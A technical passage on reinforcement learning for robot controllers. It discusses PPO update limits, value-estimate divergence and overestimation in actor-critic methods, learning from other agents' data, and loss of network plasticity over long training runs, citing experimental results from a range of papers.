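In the original PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues compared several limits on seven simulated control tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because the policy on the half-cheetah task ended up far worse than it had started. A clip range of 0.2 scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. Having some limit clearly matters. The differences between clip ranges are only a rough guide with so few runs, but 0.2 is a reasonable starting value.

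The main alternative to clipping is a KL penalty. Schulman and colleagues subtracted from the objective β times the KL divergence between the old and new policies. They adjusted β after each batch, doubling it if the divergence was more than 1.5 times a target and halving it if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5. The best adaptive version scored 0.74, and the best fixed β scored 0.72. An engineer has good reason to combine a penalty with clipping, because a clipped sample contributes no gradient and so can't pull the policy back toward the old one, as a penalty does.

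The program can also limit an update by ending its passes over a batch early. Sun and colleagues removed clipping, measured the average of |ρ − 1| after each pass, and moved to the next batch once it exceeded a threshold. This did better than PPO on many simulated control tasks, and the threshold replaces two settings, the clip range and the number of passes. Their theorem does not explain this result, because with γ = 0.99 its penalty is 99 times the largest gain the same change could bring, so it never guarantees an improvement. The practical case for early stopping is that it responds to how far the policy has moved, which the clip range does not control.

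Extra passes get more out of each batch, but each one moves the policy further from the policy that collected the data. This drift matters most when the limit is loose. Lowering the learning rate during training reduces overshoot by making later steps smaller, but it doesn't keep the policy within the clip range, as Sun and colleagues' ratios show. Engineers should therefore log the average KL divergence and the largest and smallest ratios after the last pass, because the share of clipped samples alone can look harmless while a few ratios are extreme.

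### Steps too large for the noise

A larger batch justifies a larger policy update. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) treat everything PPO does with one batch as a single large step in a noisy direction. The clip range and the number of passes over the batch determine the size of the step, and the amount of data determines how noisy its direction is.

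The paper compares this with a simple problem, minimising the squared distance to a point in 50 dimensions when each gradient contains random error. With a step size of 0.9, the learner moves quickly and then bounces around at a calculated distance of about 4.5 from the point. With 0.1, it settles at about 0.5. With 0.003, it would end up closer still, but after 300 steps it has covered only about 84% of the distance.

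PPO behaved similarly on a simulated walking task with 512 different body shapes. With a loose limit, the success rate stopped rising early, although the policy was still changing a great deal from batch to batch. When Beukman and colleagues restarted training from a stalled checkpoint with a tighter limit, learning resumed at once, and the success rate reached that of runs that had used the tighter limit throughout. Loosening the limit on a good policy lowered its success rate to the plateau of the loose-limit runs. This is strong evidence that step size caused these plateaus, because a network that had lost the ability to learn, which can also happen during long PPO runs, would not have recovered so easily. Tuning the learning rate could not make up for a limit that was much too loose.

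One way to compare settings is to divide the number of steps in a batch by the KL divergence that the update produces. A batch of 2,000 steps that produces a divergence of 0.02 has a ratio of 100,000. Low ratios made learning plateau early, and high ratios made it too slow to finish. The best ratio rose with the training budget, so a longer run should use more data per update or smaller updates.

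When running more simulators in parallel supplies more data, Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the learning rate and minibatch size fixed and processing more minibatches. An earlier team had used minibatches of 98,304 steps on five simulated tasks with robot hands and arms. Cutting the minibatches to 16,384 steps, with no other change, improved PPO substantially.

Their largest experiment used Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics world with randomly generated tasks. The standard setup, with about 2,000 parallel environments, stopped improving before ten billion steps and later got worse. With more than a million environments on 128 graphics processors, performance kept improving up to a trillion steps. To save time, they departed from their recipe in this run by also enlarging the minibatches and raising the learning rate. All the tasks in their analysis gave frequent rewards, so the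 results may not carry over to tasks where rewards are rare.

### What this means for a lab with one robot

A robot that acts 20 times a second would need almost 14 hours to collect one step for each of a million environments, and about 1,600 years to collect a trillion steps. Beukman and colleagues note that a program can imitate parallel environments by storing experience until the batch is large enough. The update can then be computed in the same way, but on hardware the battery drains and the joints wear while the batch fills. The robot also keeps using the same policy during that time. If the last update damaged the policy, the robot would behave badly for 100 seconds with a batch of 2,000 steps, or 55 minutes with a batch of 65,536.

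A single robot is unlikely to reach these plateaus. When Beukman and colleagues varied the training length, their shortest run was 100 million steps, which would take a robot 58 days of continuous operation. Over a shorter run, very small policy updates would mostly waste data. The A1 robot learned to walk in fewer than 20,000 steps, not enough to fill ten PPO batches of 2,000. A lab with one robot will usually do better running PPO in a simulator, with many copies and large batches, and using an off-policy method for any learning on the robot. If it does fine-tune with PPO on the robot, few passes over each batch and an early stop are safer than a very large batch.

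### When the task or the plant keeps changing

A limit that steadies learning on a fixed task can fail when the task changes. In *Local Guidance, Global Impact*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on three levels of a video game in sequence. PPO could learn each level from scratch, but here its performance collapsed after the first level. Widening the clip range to allow the larger changes a new level might require didn't prevent the collapse, and neither did refreshing the network's weights. Before the collapse, the policy changed rapidly without improving.

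Adding a KL penalty or a similar one improved matters. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the updates: such a penalty resists changes to the weights that alter the actions a lot, and leaves others alone. But an ordinary penalty keeps growing with distance, so they replaced it with one based on a bell curve:

penalty = ½ (1 − e^(−(ρ − 1)²))

The penalty never exceeds ½. Its pull toward the old policy is strongest at a ratio of about 1.7 and has almost disappeared at 3. A second change is to measure the ratio against several recent policies instead of only the one that collected the batch. The method did better than its competitors on games, simulated robots and language models. On a real machine, the fading pull allows a large move toward a better behaviour, but also toward a dangerous one that the critic has overrated.

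Gradual change in the robot may need a different kind of restraint. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) varied the body mass of simulated robots every ten episodes, much as a changing load might. Methods that protected earlier learning did better than methods that reset part of the network. Their own method keeps a chain of copies of the weights, each changing more slowly than the last, and they report that it was much more robust than PPO. It differs from PPO in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the trust region. Still, PPO measures each step only from the latest policy, so small steps in the same direction can add up. If each update shifts a joint's mean target by 0.007 radians in the same direction, each satisfies TRPO's limit, but after a hundred updates the target has moved by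 40 degrees.

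## Keeping value estimates accurate while the data shift

The off-policy methods that suit a single robot depend heavily on the critic. Errors in the critic's value estimates soon cause errors in the robot's behaviour, which produces the data the critic learns from next.

### Learning from predictions

The critic's target, r + γQ(s′, a′), includes the critic's own estimate of future rewards. Learning one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*. If Q(s′, a′) is 10 too high and γ is 0.99, the target is 9.9 too high, even if the recorded data are correct.

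In a table with a separate entry for every state, such errors disappear as long as the program keeps updating all the entries. But a neural network shares its weights among states, so raising one estimate can also raise the estimate used to compute the target.

Two states and one weight are enough to show the danger. The example is a slightly simpler version of one that van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, take from earlier theory. The critic estimates the value of the first state as w and that of the second as 2w. All rewards are zero, the first state leads to the second, and the second ends the episode, so the correct w is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, the updates are

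first transition: w ← w + 0.1 × (0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098 w

second transition: w ← w + 0.1 × (0 − 2w) × 2 = 0.6 w

The last factor of 2 is the gradient, because the second estimate changes twice as fast as w.

If the program trains only on the first transition, each update raises the target by more than it raises the estimate. After 50 updates, w has grown about 107-fold. A robot could produce such data if someone stopped every run when it reached the second state and the software treated the stop as an interruption rather than the end of the episode.

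Alternating updates on the two transitions multiplies w by 0.66 per pair, which leaves about 1.5% of the error after ten pairs. An agent that runs each episode to its end visits both states equally often, so its own visits supply the missing correction. w still shrinks with five updates on the first transition for each one on the second, but it grows with six.

Divergence of this kind requires a combination of function approximation (such as a neural network), bootstrapping and off-policy data. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call this combination the *deadly triad*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that with on-policy data, the simplest bootstrapping method converges to a good approximation if the estimates are linear in the weights. That guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

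A weaker result holds for Q-learning, which bootstraps from the highest-rated next action. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, prove that with linear estimates its weights stay bounded on average if the agent collects its own data with a suitably randomised policy that favours highly rated actions. Theorists had long believed that the weights could grow without limit even in the linear case. The result requires no target network or replay buffer. However, it only guarantees that the weights reach a bounded region, which may include poor estimates.

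### Large errors that later shrink

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN, a Q-learning agent with a deep network, on 57 Atari games to see how often the triad causes trouble in practice. They tried 336 combinations of settings. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They used the term *soft divergence* for cases where an estimate passed that limit.

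Value estimates did not grow without bound in any run, but plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 61% of runs. Estimates often rose above a million and later returned to plausible levels. Controllers with unrealistic values tended to play worse, although a few played reasonably well with values around 1,000, probably because the critic still ranked the actions correctly.

Even if a critic's value estimates eventually recover, a robot acts on the bad estimates in the meantime. An engineer can check for them during training. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so a critic that predicts 150 is certainly wrong. Comparing predictions with the discounted returns the robot actually obtains from the same states will reveal smaller errors too.

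### Why the actor finds overrated actions

Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 50, and the critic's estimates contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 57.7. A policy that picks the highest-rated action therefore tends to pick one whose value is estimated too high. Bootstrapping makes this *overestimation* accumulate. If every target is 0.1 too high and γ is 0.99, the estimates end up 10 too high.

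Continuous actions can't be listed and compared, but an actor that follows the critic's gradient causes the same overestimation. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved this under mild assumptions in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. They also tested DDPG, an older actor-critic algorithm, on a simulated hopper and walker, and found that the critic's predictions were clearly higher than the returns the policy earned over 1,000 episodes.

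Another experiment on the hopper varied how quickly the targets followed the critic. While the policy stayed fixed, the value estimates converged at every speed. When the policy also learned from the critic, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge. The failure therefore came from the interaction between policy and critic, in which inflated estimates worsen the policy and a poor policy leads to more inflated estimates.

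Trying an action whose value is overestimated can correct the estimate, as it did for the active agents in the Atari experiments. But a physical robot may fall each time it corrects an estimate this way, so it is better to reduce the error before the robot acts on it.

### Target networks and twin critics

A *target network* is a slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies the estimates used in the targets. The program either copies the critic's current weights into it at intervals or moves its weights a small fraction of the way toward them. Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm TD3 moves them 0.5% of the way at every other critic update. At that rate, the old weights' share falls to 37% after 400 critic updates, which take 20 seconds with one update per action and 20 actions a second.

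In the two-state example, a target network replaced every 50 updates reduces the growth in w over the first 50 updates from 107-fold to about twofold. But w still roughly doubles with each replacement, because the data lack the second transition. The slower growth gives corrective data more time to arrive, but a fall also takes longer to affect the value estimates for the steps that led to it.

*Twin critics* address overestimation directly. The program trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

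target = r + γ × min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

When the target uses the lower of two critics' estimates, an action gets an inflated target only if both critics overrate it. This still happens because the critics learn from the same buffer and targets, so they can overrate the same actions.

Taking the minimum of the two estimates also makes the result too low. If both errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5, the lower estimate is 2.8 too low on average. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites several studies that found this underestimation in practice. Fujimoto and colleagues consider it a lesser problem than overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and the low values don't spread through later targets. But an agent that avoids a good action collects no evidence that the action is good, so it needs deliberate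 exploration to correct the error.

TD3 adds two more precautions. It updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, so that the critic's error has time to fall. It also adds a little random noise to the next action in each target, so that a narrow spike in the critic's estimates has less influence. Fujimoto and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the average return over ten runs of a million steps:

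| Simulated robot | TD3 | Without twin critics | Without actor delay | Without target noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,590 | 8,988 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 2,407 | 2,393 |
| Walker2D | 4,565 | 2,579 | 4,696 | 4,033 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 3,754 | 4,155 |

Twin critics mattered most. Removing them cut the return by 80% on the Ant task but raised it slightly on HalfCheetah. Adding any one component to the basic algorithm usually made little difference, so an engineer should start with all of them and test removals on the actual task.

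Double Q-learning is an alternative that needs less computation. It chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with another. In the Atari experiments, using the target network for the evaluation cut soft divergence to about 10% of runs. The same approach helped little in actor-critic methods, where the policy changes so slowly that the target network and the current critic make nearly the same errors.

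### Choosing data, inputs and the number of updates

The program can also bootstrap less by using a *multi-step target*, which adds up several recorded rewards before including an estimate. In the Atari study, plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 94% of runs with one-step targets and in 21% with ten-step targets. But the later rewards depend on actions that an older policy chose, so the target partly evaluates that policy instead of the current one.

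How the program samples the replay buffer also matters. *Prioritised replay* samples an entry more often if the critic's last error on it was large, which moves the training data further from what the policy visits. As van Hasselt and colleagues strengthened the prioritisation, soft divergence rose from 2% to 23% of runs, even with double Q-learning. Sampling every entry with equal probability is the safer default.

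A network can also extrapolate too freely from its inputs. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) extended TD3 by giving the critic a learned description of each state and action as extra input. On the simulated Ant, where the agent collected its own data, the return rose overall but had large dips that coincided with jumps in the critic's estimates. They suspect that the larger input made the critic extrapolate more to unfamiliar actions, and reducing the input's size changed how stable the estimates were.

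One remedy was to clip the estimate inside each target to the range of the critic's values for recorded states and actions. This steadied the critic until new data could correct it. However, if the critic already overrates the recorded actions, the permitted range is too wide.

They also *normalise* several of the network's inputs, dividing each vector by the average absolute size of its entries. For example, (2, −4, 6) becomes (0.5, −1, 1.5). This keeps the inputs on a constant scale while the learned description changes. It worked better than two common normalisation methods, but the layers that follow no longer receive the vector's overall size.

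Making fewer updates per recorded step lowers the risk that the critic learns wrong values where data are missing, but the robot has to collect more data. The safe number of updates varies. The A1 robot learned to walk with 20 critic updates per action, so frequent updates can work with a suitable algorithm.

An update schedule that adapts may be easier to get right than a fixed one. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 33,000 experiments on a task from a drinking-water plant, in which the agent sets three gains of a conventional pump controller. Adaptive update schedules, combined with policies whose actions stay within fixed bounds, remained reliable over a wide range of settings. A bell-curve policy that follows the critic's gradient, which is a common choice, was among the least reliable. The critic never bootstraps in this task because each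 choice of gains gets its full reward at once, so actor-critic methods can evidently be fragile even without the deadly triad.

### When another agent collects the data

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two DDPG agents on the simulated hopper from one shared buffer. Only one controlled the hopper. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. Fujimoto et al. attribute this to *extrapolation error*, unrealistic value estimates for actions that the data rarely contain.

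The Atari experiments with active and passive agents, described earlier, extended this comparison. The passive agent's failure became known as the *tandem effect*. Ostrovski and colleagues then tested whether bootstrapping caused this failure. When they trained the passive network on the active agent's targets, its overestimation disappeared, but it still failed in all but the easiest games.

They also repeated the version in which a copy of a competent agent trains on the original's play, but had the copy learn from complete recorded returns instead of bootstrapping. The copy's predictions for the recorded actions became accurate, but its performance still collapsed. If the network overrates even one rare action, the policy will choose it, however accurate the estimates for the usual actions are.

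Bootstrapping still makes the decline worse. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) repeated the experiment with the competent copy and found a milder decline on most games with recorded returns than with Q-learning. Policy churn, the rapid change in preferred actions after each update, may explain part of the collapse. Schaul and colleagues point out that the copy's preferred actions keep changing even though it can never test the changes.

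In Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments, the tandem effect shrank substantially when the passive agent generated 10% to 20% of its own training data, and disappeared at 50%. Giving the passive agent more updates on the same data made the effect worse.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found something similar with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and trains its policy inside that model. In tests on 31 simulated tasks, including walking and handling objects, agents that learned only from another agent's record generally did worse. Their policies exploited errors in the learned model and then led them into unfamiliar states. Letting them collect 10% of their data themselves restored performance.

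An adaptive version needed only 5.67% on average. It collected new data when the model's prediction error in test episodes exceeded 1.35 times its error on stored data. The test episodes also take robot time. Training on only the later, more expert half of the record worsened performance, while adding exploratory data improved it.

A controller can sometimes learn from varied data recorded by other policies instead of collecting its own. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained TD3 and DDPG entirely on recordings from noisy DDPG agents. TD3 clearly outperformed the agents that made the recordings, but DDPG did not. Ostrovski and colleagues, whose own buffer held one million steps, attribute that paper's strong Atari results to the size of its datasets, which held up to 200 million steps, an amount few robots can supply.

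### Errors that an agent's own data leave in place

The tandem experiments suggest that an agent should collect its own data, but *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) shows that this may not be enough. If an action's full reward arrives at once, trying an overrated action corrects its estimated value, an effect the paper calls *corrective feedback*. With bootstrapping, the target depends on the estimate for the next state. While that estimate is wrong, visiting the earlier state more often only trains the earlier state's estimate further toward a wrong target.

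One example is a tree with seven states. In each episode, the agent starts at the root, goes left or right twice, and earns a reward at one of four leaves. The program updates the root's estimates in every episode, but an agent that acts randomly reaches any given leaf in only a quarter of them. The program therefore updates the estimates near the root using leaf estimates that are still wrong. Because states share weights, these updates can also make correct estimates wrong. Updating the leaves first and then working upward removes the errors in a few rounds.

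Kumar and colleagues prove that in a family of such tasks with 2^H states, learning from the agent's own visits can need on the order of γ^(−H) rounds of updates. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and H = 20, that is about a million rounds. With γ = 0.99 it is only 1.2, so the bound is weak at the discount factors engineers normally use.

The experiments are stronger evidence. On small tasks, Kumar and colleagues changed only how often the program trained on each transition. They gave it a network that could represent the correct values and every possible transition, so missing data can't explain the failures they saw. Weighting transitions by how often the current policy visited them sometimes led to a permanently poor solution. Weighting by all past policies' visits, as a replay buffer does, caused this less often, but the critic's error sometimes jumped and the return fell, even when the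 policy had been close to optimal.

Their algorithm, also called DisCor, trains a second network to estimate Δ, the error that has accumulated in the critic's value for each state and action. It then weights each recorded step by

weight ∝ e^(−γ Δ(s′, a′) / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weight depends on the error. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 10, a step whose target has an estimated error of 10 gets 37% of the weight of one with an accurate target. In the two-state example, the first transition would count for less until the second had corrected w.

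Kumar and colleagues added this weighting to SAC and trained one policy on ten simulated manipulation tasks. The success rate was 50% higher than with plain SAC. After 500,000 steps, the agent had made progress on seven tasks, compared with three for SAC. On standard simulated robots, where SAC already does well, the improvement was small. The method also needs an extra network to estimate Δ. This network learns by bootstrapping, so its estimates of which targets are reliable can be wrong.

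### When to rely on self-collected data

The two sets of experiments are consistent. An agent's own data correct an overrated action if the agent tries it and the consequences soon appear in the reward or in states it often visits. If a walking robot overrates a long stride and tries it, it falls within about a second. The fall ends the episode, so the critic's target contains no estimate, as with the second transition in the example. Correction is much weaker for a cooling controller whose mistake lowers the reward only hours later, because that lower reward reaches the action's value through a long chain of estimates, and some of the states in the chain may be rare.

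The data must also stay varied. Schaul and colleagues removed random actions from their Atari agents and let a slowly changing copy of the network choose the actions, which removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour. Performance then collapsed in most games.

A learner needs data from its own actions, which some seemingly cautious arrangements don't provide. An engineer might freeze a good policy on the robot and let a copy keep learning from the data that policy collects, or let a new insulin controller learn in the background while a tested one runs the pump. In both cases the learner is a passive agent. It puts nobody at risk while it learns, but its value estimates for the actions it prefers remain untested. It should get a supervised trial with a small share of control before anyone relies on it. A similar problem arises when a policy moves from simulation to hardware.

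When trying overrated actions is too dangerous, the algorithm can keep the policy close to actions in the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup did this with a network that proposes actions similar to the recorded ones; the critic then picks the best proposal. *QF3* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that is still collecting data. Its policy generates an action through a series of small adjustments, and the algorithm limits how far the critic can push these adjustments away from actions in the replay buffer. Such limits reduce extrapolation but slow the discovery of good untried actions.

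Current methods still combine several partial remedies. *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses the lower of two critics and a slowly changing target policy. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) instead brings the training data closer to what the next policy will visit, so that the critic is accurate there before the policy changes. On simulated control tasks, the method improved on PPO by a median of only 1%, and it could do worse where PPO's policy was nearly deterministic.

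## Keeping the network able to learn over long runs

Accurate value estimates and limits on updates help only while the networks can still learn. The actor and the critic have to fit inputs and targets that change with the policy. After long training, a network may fit new targets slowly or not at all, which researchers call *plasticity loss*. If performance collapses at that point, the controller may never recover, even with good data.

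### How neurons stop responding

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results to a constant called the bias. An activation function then turns this sum, the *pre-activation*, into the neuron's output. A common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. If updates make the pre-activation negative in every state the robot visits, the neuron always outputs zero and its weights receive no gradient. Such a neuron is inactive, or "dead", and can respond again only if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs.

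The tanh function, which many robot controllers use, flattens out at both ends. At a pre-activation of 5, the gradient that passes through the neuron is more than 5,000 times smaller than at 0. The neuron's output is then nearly constant, and the neuron hardly learns.

In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents to collect jewels in small mazes and gave them 100 new mazes in each of ten rounds. In later rounds, agents that kept their weights did worse than agents that restarted from random weights, although all the mazes came from the same distribution. The decline was larger where the weights had grown more and where more neurons were inactive. This is only a correlation, and researchers have not agreed on a cause.

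### Measuring the decline

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, tracked two quantities that an engineer can compute from saved checkpoints.

The *feature rank* estimates how many independent quantities the last hidden layer still represents. To measure it, the engineer runs a batch of states through the network and writes the layer's outputs for each state as one row of a matrix. The batch should contain more states than the layer has neurons. If the matrix has singular values d₁, d₂, …, dₙ in decreasing order, the rank is the smallest k for which

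(d₁² + … + dₖ²) / (d₁² + … + dₙ²) > 0.99

If the squares are 90, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1, for example, the first two make up 99.5% of the total, so the rank is 2. A fairly low rank can be harmless, because it may mean the network ignores irrelevant detail. On Atari, the dangerous ranks seemed to be those below 10.

*Capacity loss* measures directly how well a checkpoint can learn something new:

1. A new network with random weights controls the simulated robot for a few thousand steps, and the program records the states and the network's outputs.
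2. The program copies the checkpoint and trains the copy to reproduce those outputs, with a fixed number of passes over the data.
3. The error that remains is the capacity loss. For a critic it is the squared error, and for an actor the KL divergence.

The engineer repeats steps 2 and 3 on later checkpoints with the same data. If the error rises across checkpoints, the network is losing plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) uses a variant that needs no second network. The targets are the checkpoint's own predictions plus random offsets between −1 and 1, and the score is the fraction of the resulting error that the checkpoint can remove in a fixed number of updates. Every checkpoint starts with about the same error, so the scores are easier to compare.

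### How PPO collapsed

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games for 100 million frames and on four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator for 5 million steps. They tested each robot with tanh and with ReLU activations. They ran each configuration with five random seeds and used no normalisation layers. To vary the strain on the network, they made four, six or eight passes over each batch in the games and 10, 15 or 20 with the robots.

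The pre-activations grew in every game and robot task. The actor's feature rank fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot set-ups, and performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. Extra passes made the collapse happen sooner, but PPO with the standard four passes also collapsed in the game Phoenix when training continued to 200 million steps. The critic's rank was still high when the actor collapsed in Phoenix, so an engineer needs to check both networks.

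In the Atari games, the collapsed policy had high entropy, unlike a policy that has committed too early to one behaviour. Nearly all the neurons in the last hidden layer had become inactive, so the output layer received zeros. Its output depended only on its biases, which gave the same, nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. Someone looking only at average entropy would see what looked like healthy exploration, although the policy no longer reacted to the game. Measuring how much the action probabilities differ *between* states reveals the problem.

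Entropy is a less reliable sign on robots. With tanh and continuous actions, the variation between states sometimes dropped and sometimes exploded, so feature rank and capacity loss are safer to log.

### Why clipping stops protecting the policy

Clipping removes a sample's gradient once the probability of its action has changed too far, but updates for other states can still move that probability. Inactive neurons make this spillover much worse. Moalla and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has a single active neuron, and the following numbers show the same effect:

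1. The neuron's output is 1 in state x and 3 in state y. The policy chooses between two actions, each with probability 0.5 in both states, and the batch shows that the first action was good in both.
2. Both states use the same output weights, so an update for either state makes the first action more likely in both.
3. With a clip range of 0.2, the sample from y loses its gradient when the probability there reaches 0.6. At that point the probability in x is only 0.53.
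4. The sample from x keeps pushing until its own probability reaches 0.6. By then the probability in y is 0.77, which is 1.54 times its old value instead of at most 1.2.

In a healthy network, states x and y activate different combinations of neurons, so an update for one state affects the other less. If the one remaining neuron had outputs of opposite sign in the two states, each update would instead undo the other, and a good action could become less likely in one of the states.

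In the experiments, the probability ratios went furthest below the clipping limit when the rank was very low and many neurons were inactive. On the robots, the ratios approached zero and infinity before a collapse. While the features were still rich, though, the ratios showed no clear relation to the rank. The failure of clipping therefore helps explain the final collapse, but not the long decline before it. Around the collapse, each new batch improved PPO's objective less and the capacity loss rose sharply, which is why further training didn't restore the policy.

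### When exploration noise is the problem

A controller can also stop adapting because its actions vary too little. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies this in PPO policies that draw actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A typical draw lies about σ from the mean, so the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the mean has a magnitude of about 1/σ. For the joint angle in the earlier examples, that is 20 when σ is 0.05 radians and 200 when σ is 0.005.

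Under fairly mild assumptions, the average gradient provably grows at least in proportion to 1/σ when σ changes little between batches. The *sharpness* of the objective, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, grows at least as fast as 1/σ². With plain gradient descent, a tenfold drop in σ would therefore reduce the largest stable learning rate about a hundredfold.

Grieco and colleagues' main test was Slippery Ant, a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose friction changes every two million steps. Dohare and colleagues had earlier used it to show that standard PPO collapses, and that changing the optimiser and penalising large weights together prevent this. Grieco and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 seeds and found that σ collapsed along with the reward, while the weight penalty kept σ higher. They then ran standard PPO but forced σ to follow the values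 from the penalised runs, and the reward was about the same as in those runs. When they let σ shrink and lowered the learning rate to match, PPO no longer collapsed, but the reward levelled off slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.

This is good evidence that some failures attributed to a damaged network are failures of exploration. It doesn't explain the Atari collapse, where entropy was high and the neurons were inactive. Measuring capacity loss can distinguish the two cases. If capacity loss is steady while σ has become very small, the engineer should restore some noise. If capacity loss has risen, more noise won't repair the network.

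Grieco and colleagues also trained a simulated Franka arm to reach targets, then locked its base joint and continued training for 500 rounds. Resetting σ to its initial value of 1 let the policies solve the changed task within 100 rounds. This worked far better than continuing with the small σ or using a stronger entropy bonus. They then ran one policy per method on a real arm, with 50 targets each. The policy trained with the reset scored 0.045, and the others scored between −0.013 and −0.009. The difference is statistically clear across targets, but testing only one policy per method gives little information about how results vary between training runs.

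The real arm did not learn during this test. The 100 rounds used 9.8 million simulated steps, which would take nearly six days of practice at 20 steps a second, so the noise reset belongs in the simulator.

### Remedies that act throughout training

Juliani and Ash compared several remedies under PPO. In one condition each round brought new mazes, in another the new mazes joined the old ones, and in a third the program shuffled the positions of the inputs. The results in the mazes were:

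| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerative regularisation | Penalises distance from the initial weights | Helped in all three conditions |
| Soft shrink and perturb | After every update, shrinks the weights slightly and adds a little random initialisation | Helped in all three, with the best results on unseen mazes |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales each layer's pre-activations to a standard mean and spread | Restored training performance, but did not reliably help on unseen mazes |
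| ReDo | Gives inactive neurons new random weights | Helped somewhat, but lost useful earlier learning |
| Final-layer reset | Gives the output layers new random weights at each change | Failed in all three |
| Plasticity injection | Freezes the old output layer and adds a new trainable one | Worse than no remedy |

Results in the video game CoinRun were similar. Soft shrink and perturb combined with layer normalisation did best overall, but all the tasks had discrete actions. Each update multiplied the weights by 0.999999, so without any gradient to maintain them, the old weights would fall to 37% of their size after a million updates. On a robot, this gradual shrinking could erase a skill that no longer appears in the current data, such as recovering from a rare stumble.

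Moalla and colleagues extended the idea of a trust region to the network's interior. Their penalty, Proximal Feature Optimization, is the squared change in the pre-activations since the policy that collected the batch:

penalty = average of ‖φ_new(s) − φ_old(s)‖²

Here φ(s) is the list of pre-activations in the last hidden layer for state s. The penalty uses pre-activations because an inactive ReLU neuron passes back no gradient from its output. In the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, the penalty raised the rank, reduced the number of inactive neurons and brought the probability ratios closer to the clipping limits. None of the 15 runs in either game collapsed. It was the most consistent of the remedies tested.

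Sharing all layers except the output layers between the actor and critic also helped in these two games, where rewards are frequent. It hurt in Gravitar, where rewards are rare and the critic's features deteriorated first. When Moalla and colleagues hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, sharing hurt there too. Separate networks are therefore safer for a controller that seldom receives a reward.

In the most relevant comparison for off-policy control, Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated robots, with random errors added to the sensor readings or the actions. Layer normalisation and periodic full resets both improved results on the two harder tasks, but not on the easier walking robot, where sensor noise helped to preserve plasticity. The advantage of resets over plain SAC grew as sensor noise increased. Resets alone did better than resets with layer normalisation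 at every level of sensor noise, so combining two remedies that work separately isn't always better than using one.

In the worst case, a running four-legged robot with very noisy sensors, the main failure was that the critic's value estimates diverged and never recovered. Layer normalisation mainly prevented this divergence, and some plasticity loss still occurred. A sudden failure is therefore a reason to check the critic's values before blaming a gradual loss of plasticity.

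### Optimiser settings

The optimiser Adam can make updates too large when the training target changes. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the usual settings, the first average adapts over about ten updates and the second over about a thousand. If the gradient suddenly becomes much larger, the numerator rises well before the denominator. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) derives the size of the resulting updates. For a very large jump, the first update is about three times the intended size, and the paper's formula gives a peak of about 6.6 times after a dozen updates.

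The jumps measured in PPO were much smaller. The gradient grew by about 29% after each new batch. By the same formula, this makes updates at most 27% too large.

One remedy keeps Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square but resets the step counter whenever a new batch arrives. Adam uses the counter to correct for averages that started at zero, so the reset prevents updates from overshooting when the gradient jumps. It also shrinks updates when the gradient hasn't jumped: the first is about 32% of its normal size and the sixteenth about 15%. Part of the benefit may come from these smaller steps. PPO did better with the counter reset than with ordinary Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games. Erasing the averages as well made performance much worse.

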